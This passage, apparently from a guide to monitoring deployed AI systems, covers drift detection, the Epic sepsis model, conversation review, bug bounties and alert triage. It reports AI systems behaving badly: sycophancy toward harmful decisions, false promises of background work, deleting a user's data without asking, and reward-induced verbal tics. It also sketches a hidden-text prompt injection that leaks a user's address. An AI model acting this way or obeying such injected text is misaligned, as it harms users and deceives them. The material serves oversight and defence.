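In this formula, x_t is the latest count, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Teams often set k to half the smallest increase they want to catch. The total S never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot offset a later bad one.

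Suppose the software normally misses four sepsis cases a week. The hospital sets k to 1 and raises an alarm when S passes 5.

| Week | Missed cases (x) | x − μ − k | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | +3 | 6 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming. A simpler rule, triggered only by nine or more missed cases in one week, would not have raised an alarm here, although it would give somewhat more false alarms than this chart in the long run. If cases are independent, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 67 weeks. If the average rises from four missed cases to seven, the chart takes between three and four weeks to detect the change, plus the time it takes for outcomes to arrive.

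Patients are not fully independent, though, and Pan and colleagues warn that dependence in streaming data undermines simple tests. A flu outbreak can bring in dozens of similar patients in one week, so a real hospital should expect more false alarms than this calculation suggests. The hospital would also have to adjust μ for the season and the number of admissions, or the chart would raise an alarm every winter.

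### False alarms from repeated tests

Hospitals usually monitor more than one number. Suppose a team compares each of 20 inputs with its baseline every day and raises an alert when a difference is significant at the 5 percent level. If nothing has changed, the team will get an average of one false alarm a day (20 × 0.05). If the inputs are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on 64 percent of days. In practice, pulse and temperature tend to rise together, so false alarms occur in clusters, but the average is still one a day.

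The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent level by 20, so that each test uses 0.25 percent. This reduces false alarms to an average of one every 20 days. As with the twenty types of server, the stricter level means each test needs nearly twice as many patients.

Waiting to see whether an alarm persists is a limited way to tell whether it is false. Subasri and colleagues compared patients from the latest 14 days with the baseline, moving this window forward one day at a time. Consecutive windows share 13 of their 14 days, so a few unusual patients can keep a false alarm going for two weeks.

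A team can also run fewer tests by monitoring the model's predictions instead of 20 separate inputs. The predictions combine all the inputs and give more weight to those that affect the result. Most of the detectors in the clinical experiments do something like this.

### Experiments with clinical data

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of drift detection. They ran a model that looks for 14 conditions on 239,235 chest X-rays, taken at three hospital sites near Toronto before and after the pandemic began. Their detector compared the images and the model's predictions with earlier ones.

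The detector picked up the first wave after a delay, while the model's average AUROC stayed about the same. Kore and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as accuracy. A model with no category for a new disease can classify cases of it as normal and still keep its score on the old diseases. The hospital would therefore want to know about the change, even though the stable AUROC means the alert could also be called a false alarm.

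The detector's sensitivity varied in ways that nobody has fully explained. In simulated shifts between two groups of 4,000 X-rays, it detected a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30 percent. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of men, the detector needed a 40 percent increase to detect the change with 4,000 X-rays, and it did not detect it at all with 500. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) assumes 100 images a day in its simulations, so collecting 4,000 would take 40 days.

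Koch and colleagues had better results with 130,486 retinal images. Their best detector was a classifier that learns to tell old images from new ones. The team trains it on some images from each period and tests it on others. If it does better than guessing, the two periods must differ. With 500 images from each period for training and another 500 from each for testing, it always detected shifts in image quality and shifts towards patients with other conditions, and its false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level. Collecting the 1,000 new images would take ten days at 100 a day.

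The classifier needed 30,000 training images from each period to detect a change in the proportion of men and women, and still succeeded only 79 percent of the time. Collecting that many images would take ten months. But the eye model caught 66 percent of cases in both sexes, so missing this shift would have done little harm. The shifts tested were large. In the ethnicity tests, for example, the new images came from patients of a single ethnic group. When the team made the change in image quality milder, the detectors found it less often.

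Subasri and colleagues tested their mortality model on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector compared the model's predictions across groups of patients. With 14-day windows, it detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. It detected no overall shift between patients from before the pandemic and those from the pandemic as a whole, because averaging over the longer period hid the change.

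The detector found shifts after some changes in laboratory testing but not others. It found none when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin blood test for heart damage. It did find shifts at another hospital, where the number of tests for heart failure and blood clots changed. The model also became less accurate for some patients, with AUROC falling by 0.12 among those with respiratory diseases. A hospital could easily overlook such a change, because ordering fewer blood tests doesn't look like changing an AI system.

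The team then simulated retraining the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. They report that during the pandemic this increased AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged, which is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, yet the scores they report elsewhere for various diagnoses range from 0.75 to 0.87. Retraining may well have helped, but a hospital should not plan around a gain of that size.

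*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an alarm means that a model has become less accurate. The last layer of an image model multiplies its internal features by fixed weights and adds them up. If two features have the same weight, and one rises by as much as the other falls, the prediction doesn't change. The researchers altered the features of two chest X-ray models in this way. A detector that monitored the internal features raised an alarm in all six tests, although no prediction had changed, while a detector that monitored the predictions raised none.

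They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or darkening them. With samples of 200 images, the feature detector raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the prediction detector in 52 percent. But the size of the feature detector's signal did not help predict how much the model's Brier score would worsen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Measuring how far the average prediction had moved worked much better, with less than half the error of a guess based on the other kinds of alteration.

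This ranking depended on the measure of harm. The feature detector forecast losses in AUROC better, and the shift in average predictions did worse than the simple guess. In 22 of 60 cases, calibration improved after the alteration. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses a detector.

The alterations were artificial, and both models scored below the team's minimum AUROC of 0.75. Two better models showed the same gap between detecting a change and detecting harm, so weak models probably don't explain the gap.

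Drift alarms do sometimes coincide with a loss of accuracy. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023), a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays became less accurate when the images came from another manufacturer's machine or from patients of a different age, and the detector found both changes. Kore and colleagues sensibly recommend evaluating the model again after a drift alarm. Experts can do this by labeling a few hundred recent cases, which would be too expensive every week but is reasonable after an alarm.

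### The Epic sepsis model

A drift detector compares a model with its past, so it cannot detect that the model was poor from the start. A well-known example of such a model is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health record software. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In June 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that they examined nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's fact sheet. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh says that only 12 percent of alerts were followed by sepsis during the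 same hospital stay. Even if doctors responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Results from other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROC values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Good results at one hospital were therefore weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

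Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several causes, including the model's use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order may look accurate in a study but comes too late to help.

The pandemic also caused drift. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, mentions in passing a widely used sepsis alert that had to be switched off because it could not handle the change in patients.

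Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a different kind of model, is trained on each hospital's own records, and predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they set the alert threshold to catch 60 percent of cases.

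| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better everywhere. The old one, which ran silently, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7 and 14 percent. The comparison is fair because both versions were tested on the same patients, over the same period, with the same definition of sepsis.

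The absolute figures are less reassuring. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and it left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, this removed 30 percent of all sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 percent.

The results also depend on what counts as a correct prediction. The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the table counts a patient as a success if any score before sepsis passed the threshold. Wong and colleagues also found that only 2 to 4 percent of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. Both measures are valid, but a hospital that switched from the first to the second between its baseline and its next check would see a large drop even if the software's accuracy had not changed.

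An Epic spokesperson said, in a statement quoted by the health technology reporter Vaidya, that the current model's local customisation addresses the differences between hospitals, and that Epic already advises customers to validate models locally. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the current model, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

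Local customisation also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so each one needs its own baseline. A threshold of 37 at Emory caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 14 at Michigan, and using 14 at Emory would produce far more alerts. A large centre can measure its model's sensitivity in a few months. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year, 2 percent of them involving sepsis, has only 100 cases after a year, so a measured sensitivity of 60 percent could still be off by about ten percentage points in either direction.

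## Finding failures through user reports and conversation review

Most of the checks so far measure something the team chose in advance, such as the score on 500 questions or the number of missed sepsis cases. Teams usually discover a failure that nobody anticipated when a user complains, or when a person or model reviewing conversations flags something odd.

### From a complaint to a confirmed fault

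Suppose a passenger asks the airline's chatbot about a refund for a group booking, gets a wrong answer and presses the thumbs-down button. The rating alone is of little use, so to investigate, the team also needs the conversation, the policy passages the software fetched, and the versions of the model and its instructions. An explanation from the passenger would help most, but according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, users rarely provide one.

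Next, the team looks for similar complaints. Clustering software can convert each complaint into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group complaints with similar numbers. Suppose 200 of the airline's 10,000 daily conversations get a rating, and 60 of the ratings are negative. Chance alone will move that 60 up or down by about eight from day to day. A new fault that spoils 100 conversations a day would add only about two negative ratings, too few to notice in the total. But if complaints about group bookings normally arrive once a week, 14 in a week would stand out. In August 2025, Anthropic could not at first tell complaints about its server faults from the usual variation in feedback.

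An engineer then tries to reproduce the fault by sending the passenger's messages to the same version of the system. One good answer doesn't rule out the fault, because it may appear only some of the time. If it appears in 5 percent of attempts, the engineer needs 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. When the fault appears, the engineer changes one part at a time, such as the policy document or a line of the instructions, until it goes away.

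OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation of a mostly harmless fault. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch. This did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of goblins increased further with GPT-5.4.

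This time, staff noticed that goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. Staff then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them. The mentions had also spread to responses outside that personality.

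OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding agent to limit mentions of goblins. The original complaints were about overfamiliarity, and the investigation included goblins only because one employee had happened to notice them.

### Users who never complain

Few users press the feedback button. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 0.6 percent of their 36,000 exchanges with it, but a model that labelled the mood of their next messages detected positive or negative feelings in about 8 percent, mostly negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a similar pattern in public chats, where later messages often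 contained negative feedback but rarely praise.

A user's mood is an imperfect substitute for a rating. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75 percent of sampled messages, and Nam and colleagues had to remove pasted error messages because the model mislabeled them as anger. About a third of the conversations contained only one message from the user, so there was no reaction to label.

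Other users don't know that anything went wrong. If the airline's chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that she is not owed a refund, she may not claim one. A passenger who gets a correct refusal may press thumbs-down because he wanted the money. A team that counted only ratings would see a problem in the second conversation but not in the first.

Failures that users enjoy are the hardest to find this way, and many users enjoyed the sycophantic GPT-4o update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments with 1,604 people, in which participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

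Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found the same tendency in real use of Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed that a government was persecuting the user. Severe cases made up about 0.08 percent of conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, even when the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs, often by expressing regret, that this went against their own values.

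This suggests that ratings can reveal a harm once the user recognises it. The comparison is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Messages from satisfied users can also be a warning. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some of its users. A support team that sorted messages into complaints and compliments might well have filed these as compliments and missed the warning.

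### Having a model read the conversations

A team can look for failures without waiting for reports. The airline's staff already read 200 conversations a week, and a model can read far more. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to review 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small, cheap model first discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and described what had happened. Software clustered the descriptions, and a model summarised each cluster.

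The team checked the graders against human ratings. The cheap model kept almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations in the first pass and dropped the rest. More than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it on all but the severe ones.

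To confirm the grader's results, the airline's staff would read some of the flagged conversations to count false alarms, and some of the unflagged ones to estimate how many failures the grader misses.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a reason to expect misses. They had a model plant four kinds of error in good answers to 500 difficult questions. One example is a database command that should delete inactive accounts but has lost its condition, so it deletes every account. Two models then revised each flawed answer, once with simulated user feedback and once without. The larger model, which had also planted the errors, fixed 96 percent of them with feedback and 86 percent without. In 1,000 real conversations, the figures were 89 and 70 percent.

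The team then took the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a grader choose the better revision. In the real conversations, it chose the corrected answer 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. These figures are shaky because the grader could also declare a tie, so guessing would not produce 50 percent, and because the team used a model to decide which revisions had fixed the problem. In real conversations, that model's judgments agreed only weakly with a human's. For the planted errors the agreement was strong, but the grader still chose the larger model's corrected answer only 55 percent of the time.

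Graders also did worse on errors they could not have fixed themselves. As grader, the larger model recognised the corrected answer in 88 percent of cases where it could repair the error unaided, and in 72 percent of cases where it needed feedback to do so. If the airline used the same model as chatbot and grader, the grader would tend to overlook the chatbot's mistakes. A passenger who writes "I called, and your staff say that's wrong" provides information that neither the chatbot nor the grader has.

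### Looking where the mood gets worse

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI chooses which conversations to review based on users' reactions. A grader searches past ChatGPT conversations for ones where the user's mood worsens. It then checks whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused this, and quotes its evidence. Software groups similar findings to reveal common themes. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

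Conversations with a worsening mood were "roughly twice as likely" to contain violations of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec. This figure counts conversations, so it doesn't mean the method found twice as many different faults. Sheahan gives no raw numbers and doesn't say whether the comparison group was conversations with a steady mood or all conversations. It is also unclear whether the grader knew about the mood when assessing violations. A grader looking for the cause of a user's anger may be quicker to blame the chatbot.

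Even if the factor of two is accurate, most failures occur in conversations where the mood doesn't worsen. Suppose the mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 2 percent of these contain a violation, compared with 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers who read only the 5,000 would find 100 violations and miss 950. They would read half as many conversations per violation as they would among the rest, which helps in collecting examples of faults, but they could not use the result to estimate how common a fault is.

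In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in words that could mean either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user came back annoyed that all the data was gone. Without that complaint, the mistake would have been hard to recognise. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In a third, it ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight times in a row. Each offer would look harmless to a grader that read one reply at a time.

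Some harmful conversations were caught by luck. In one, ChatGPT polished a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The grader flagged the conversation because it took the pleas in the draft as a sign that the user was upset. In another, ChatGPT coached a user who was interested in a girl on how to make her cry. The method caught this because the user grew anxious about getting a reply. The girl had no way to report the conversation, and if the user had stayed cheerful, the user's mood would have given no reason to review it.

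To check the method, OpenAI compared the clusters for three models. The clusters reproduced known differences, such as GPT-5's cooler tone and fewer untrue statements compared with GPT-4o. This is reassuring, but it only tests whether the method can find differences people already knew about. Newer graders also matched human experts' labels more closely than older ones did. Bad behaviour was more common in the test set than in real traffic, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms in real use.

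Because this method relies on unhappy users, it is likely to miss failures that please users, such as telling someone that a conspiracy theory is true. Teams that use it should also review a random sample of conversations and some that users rated highly.

### What privacy costs an investigation

Engineers could diagnose faults faster if they could read every conversation, but users tell chatbots about private matters such as their illnesses and marriages. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that its controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The feedback button therefore gives engineers a conversation to examine as well as a rating. But engineers who rely on it will miss most of the failures that users enjoy or never notice.

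Aggregation lets a company study the other conversations without showing them to its staff. *Clio* (2024) describes the tool that Anthropic uses and Sharma and colleagues relied on. A model summarises aspects of each conversation, leaving out personal details, and staff see only descriptions of clusters of similar conversations. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, Clio also removes small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 chats. If a team ran a tool with that threshold on 1 percent of its traffic, a fault that affected 4,000 conversations would appear in only about 40 of those sampled, and the tool would remove their cluster from the results.

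Summaries can also misrepresent conversations, as Sharma and colleagues noticed with some of theirs during development. The researchers analyzed each conversation in isolation, so they could not see whether a user returned later and expressed regret.

Asking for consent keeps the full text available, but the people who agree may not be typical. Storage limits can also make the sample less typical. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to study trends over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that people had rated. Risky conversations became more common in that data, especially after May 2025, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from changes in the models and how much from changes in who gave feedback.

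A company can also give selected outsiders restricted access. Anthropic has run a tool called Anthropic Insights for outside partners and reviewed the output before sharing it. The company redacted descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards and gave brief reasons for each removal. Redacting these details is a reasonable precaution, but the partners have to trust the company's judgement about what to leave out.

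Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from their grader in the WildChat replays, the average error rose slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for cases in which a model concealed its uncertainty.

### Reports from outside researchers

An ordinary complaint may show that something is wrong without helping anyone find the cause. In spring 2026, an executive at the chip maker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not tell from this complaint which of its three changes was to blame. A researcher who wants a company to act has to do more of the investigation.

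In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of ways its products could cause harm. It covers attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other potentially harmful actions by agents, if the report shows plausible and material harm. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the reports and can pass them to each other. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500.

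Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page can make a browsing agent send the user's home address to a stranger. A usable report would include:

- the product, its version and settings, and the date of the test;
- the full text of the web page and the user's request, so that staff can repeat the attack;
- the number of attempts and successes, including the failed attempts;
- what an attacker could gain and who would be harmed;
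- a specific repair, such as making the agent ask before it sends personal details to a new recipient.

If the attack worked in 15 of 20 attempts, OpenAI could be fairly confident that it meets the 50 percent rule, because an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50 percent would succeed at least 15 times in only about 2 percent of such tests. The programme also requires researchers to attack only their own test accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*.

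The 50 percent rule saves OpenAI's staff a lot of work, because five attempts will almost always reproduce an attack that meets it. They would need about 300 attempts for one that works 1 percent of the time. But an attacker who can reach 100,000 agents would still hijack 1,000 of them at that rate, so an attack that rarely works can reveal a serious flaw.

The programme excludes general jailbreaks, such as getting a model to be rude, although OpenAI runs private programmes for some dangerous jailbreaks. Flaws outside the listed categories can still qualify, case by case, if they directly harm users and have a specific fix. The sycophancy of April 2025 would have been a poor fit because there was no attacker and no obvious single fix. Someone who noticed that ChatGPT had begun to praise terrible ideas would probably have done better to post examples publicly.

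### Turning a failure into a test

Once the airline has confirmed that its chatbot gives wrong answers about group bookings, it should add the case to its fixed tests. Anthropic's guide recommends building tests from the bug tracker and the support queue, and describes 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures as a good start. The airline would remove the passenger's personal details, keep the question and the relevant policy passages, and write down the correct answer. The task is too vague if two experts can't independently reach the same verdict on a response.

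The team should run the new test on both the faulty and the repaired versions. If the faulty version passes, the test does not detect the failure. When the fault appears in only 5 percent of attempts, a single run will usually miss it, so the test has to repeat the question dozens of times.

The airline's tests also need to include group bookings that are due a refund, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every refund would get a perfect score. Anthropic encountered this problem while teaching Claude when to search the web, and had to include test questions that Claude should answer without searching. If the chatbot can issue refunds itself, the grader should check the booking database, because the chatbot may report a refund that never went through.

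A model may also fail a test because the test is flawed. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model initially scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a public set of tasks. A researcher found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After corrections and a switch to less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95 percent. Anthropic therefore has people read transcripts before it trusts a score.

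Tests for repaired faults belong in a regression suite, a set of tasks that the system should pass nearly every time. Even a healthy system will occasionally fail one by chance, so the team can rerun a failed task several times before raising an alert.

Deciding how broad to make the test takes judgement. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins in every new model's answers with almost no effort, but its investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and a model that overused raccoons instead would pass that test. Counting every animal would cause false alarms, since most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. A broader test could compare how often each word appears in the old and new models' answers, and a person could then review the words that increased most.

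## Sorting alerts by urgency

Failed tests, drift alarms and user complaints all produce alerts, and a team may get more of them in a day than it can investigate, so it has to triage them, or decide which come first. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide to security incident response, advises against handling incidents in order of arrival, because staff time is limited. It recommends first confirming that an incident has occurred and then estimating its severity and urgency, steps that also work for AI systems.

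### Three alerts on one morning

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a day. On Tuesday morning, the engineer on duty finds three problems. One server takes nine seconds to reply instead of three. A grader that reads 2 percent of conversations has flagged four replies from the past day that gave ten times the correct dose of a children's painkiller. The chatbot has also sounded slightly more cheerful with everyone since Monday night's update.

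The engineer starts by removing duplicates. The slow server has set off 340 alerts, one for each late reply, and software can merge them because they share a server and a time. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a filter that cut the alerts in a large cloud system from 300,000 a day to about 15,000. Its F1 score for critical alerts, which combines the share of critical alerts it kept with the share of its picks that were critical, was 0.92. If those two shares were equal, the filter would lose 8 percent of critical alerts. These are the developers' own figures.

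Merging alerts can also hide a fault. Two of the wrong doses might come from an outdated document and two from a mistake in converting milligrams to millilitres. If all four share a ticket, an engineer may replace the document and close the ticket without fixing the conversion error.

Next, the engineer checks whether each signal is real. A pharmacist can read the four replies in a few minutes, and a few test requests will show whether the server is slow. The team can check the tone by asking the old and new versions the same questions.

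The engineer then judges how severe each problem is, how many people it affects, whether the harm can be reversed and whether it is continuing. Each alert also needs an owner and a deadline.

| | Slow server | Wrong doses | Change of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Users wait six seconds longer | A child could be poisoned | Probably low, but nobody has checked |
| Reach | 5,000 conversations a day | About 200 a day | All 100,000 a day |
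| Reversible? | Yes | Not once a child has taken the medicine | Usually, unless a user has acted on bad advice |
| Continuing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner and deadline | Server team, Thursday | Engineer on duty and a pharmacist, immediately | Model team, this evening |
| First action | Send traffic to other servers | Switch off dose answers, then find and warn users | Read 100 conversations about health decisions |

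The number of users given wrong doses is an estimate. The grader found four cases in 2 percent of the traffic, which suggests about 200 a day, although chance alone means the true number could be from about 50 to 500. A ticket that mentioned only "four users" would badly understate the problem.

If 200 families a day get a wrong dose, that is about eight more every hour. The engineer should therefore switch off dose answers without waiting for the pharmacist to finish reading. If the alert is false, some users will have to look up a dose elsewhere for an hour.

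A failure's urgency can also differ from its severity. If someone had already corrected the doses, the failure would be just as severe, but nothing would need to be switched off. The urgent task would be to reach families who had received a wrong answer and might still use it.

O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a chapter on Google's approach to running large services, divides monitoring output into three types. An urgent alert, which engineers usually call a page, means that someone has to act immediately, as with the wrong doses. A ticket means that someone has to act but can safely wait a few days, as with the slow server. A log entry is a record that nobody reads unless something else goes wrong.

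A mild change in tone that reaches every user is worth an hour of reading the model's responses before anyone classes it as harmless, even if it looks like it needs only a ticket or a log entry. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers had only a vague complaint about tone, and users later found the model supporting a decision to stop taking medication.

After that, the team contains the problem, investigates it or closes the alert. Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses as the risk grows, starting with extra logging and moving up to pausing the system, asking a person for confirmation, blocking an action or isolating the system. Containment can make investigation harder, because a rollback may remove the version that engineers need to study. NIST describes a similar trade-off between quick recovery and thorough investigation. In the wrong-dose case, the engineer can save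 the conversations, instructions and document versions in a minute or two, and should not delay containment longer than that.

When the team closes an alert as false, it should also record the reason. If twenty alerts are closed for the same reason, the rule that raises them probably needs fixing. In the cloud system, the software analyzed such noisy alerts and proposed more than 300 rule changes, and engineers adopted nearly 100 of them.

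### Failure mode and effects analysis

Teams can also think about priorities before anything goes wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering, a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity (S), for occurrence (O), which is how likely the failure is, and for detection (D), which is how hard it would be to notice in time. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number:

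RPN = S × O × D

Suppose the chatbot's team rates a wrong dose 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence because it should be rare, and 3 for detection. Its RPN is 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. The team rates an unwanted change of tone 3 for severity, 7 for occurrence because many updates cause one, and 3 for detection. Its RPN is 3 × 7 × 3 = 63, so the team would work on the tone first. If one member persuaded the team to change the detection rating for a wrong dose from 3 to 4, that RPN would rise to 80 and the order would reverse.

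The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, calls the product of three such ranks nonsense. He notes that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, some of which cover as many as 24 combinations. Using the car industry's own criteria, he finds that a dangerous fault that occurs without warning and a flaw in a car's finish both score 360. Both affect about one vehicle in three, but the flaw in the finish scores as high because it is harder to detect during design.

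The detection rating causes a separate problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) asks whether a hazard is less severe just because we can detect it. Detection is relevant when a team is deciding which health checks to build, since a failure that nobody notices will last longer. But once an alert about wrong doses has arrived, the failure has already been detected, so a rating of how hard it was to detect is little help in deciding what to do next.

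The usual remedy is to rank failures by severity first. Wheeler suggests rating each aspect from 1 to 5 and writing the ratings as a three-digit code. Sorting the codes in descending order ranks failures by severity, then occurrence, then detection. In April 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with a table that assigns each failure a high, medium or low priority. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, the team must act on a high-priority failure or improve its controls. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, then added the method to its FMEA standard.

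Quality Digest illustrates the change with one failure rated 10, 8 and 3 and another rated 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance. The new table gives the most weight to severity, so it ranks them differently.

The RPN is still used. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers radiotherapy checks, relies on RPNs but acknowledges in an appendix that the multiplication lacks formal validity and that averaging several people's ratings is not justified.

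Sorting strictly by severity can also go wrong. Wheeler's code puts a failure rated 5-1-1 above one rated 4-5-5, so a disaster that will almost certainly never happen comes before serious harm that happens daily and goes unnoticed. A better approach, where the team has enough information, is to multiply real quantities instead of ranks. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

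P(violation) is the probability of a failure, and the second term is the average severity when one occurs. For the health chatbot, the team could estimate serious injuries per day. If 200 families a day get a wrong dose and 1 percent of cases end in serious injury, the expected number is two. If the new tone leads to serious injury in one conversation in a million, the expected number is 0.1. This multiplication is valid even though the inputs are guesses, because two injuries are twice as many as one.

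The calculation also shows which guess matters most. If the cheerful chatbot has started to endorse bad medical decisions and the true figure is one in 10,000, the tone causes ten serious injuries a day, five times as many as the wrong doses. Pan and colleagues warn that the severity of AI agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average severity then depends mainly on catastrophic failures that the team may never have seen.

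Pan and colleagues' own FMEA for AI systems has no scores. For each type of failure, it lists causes, warning signs and controls. For example, an agent might take an unsafe action because it has too many permissions. An attempt to delete something would be one warning sign, and the controls include narrower permissions, human confirmation and a way to undo the action. The warning signs are probably the most useful part of the method for a monitoring team, because each one is a possible alert.

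### Choosing a severity scale

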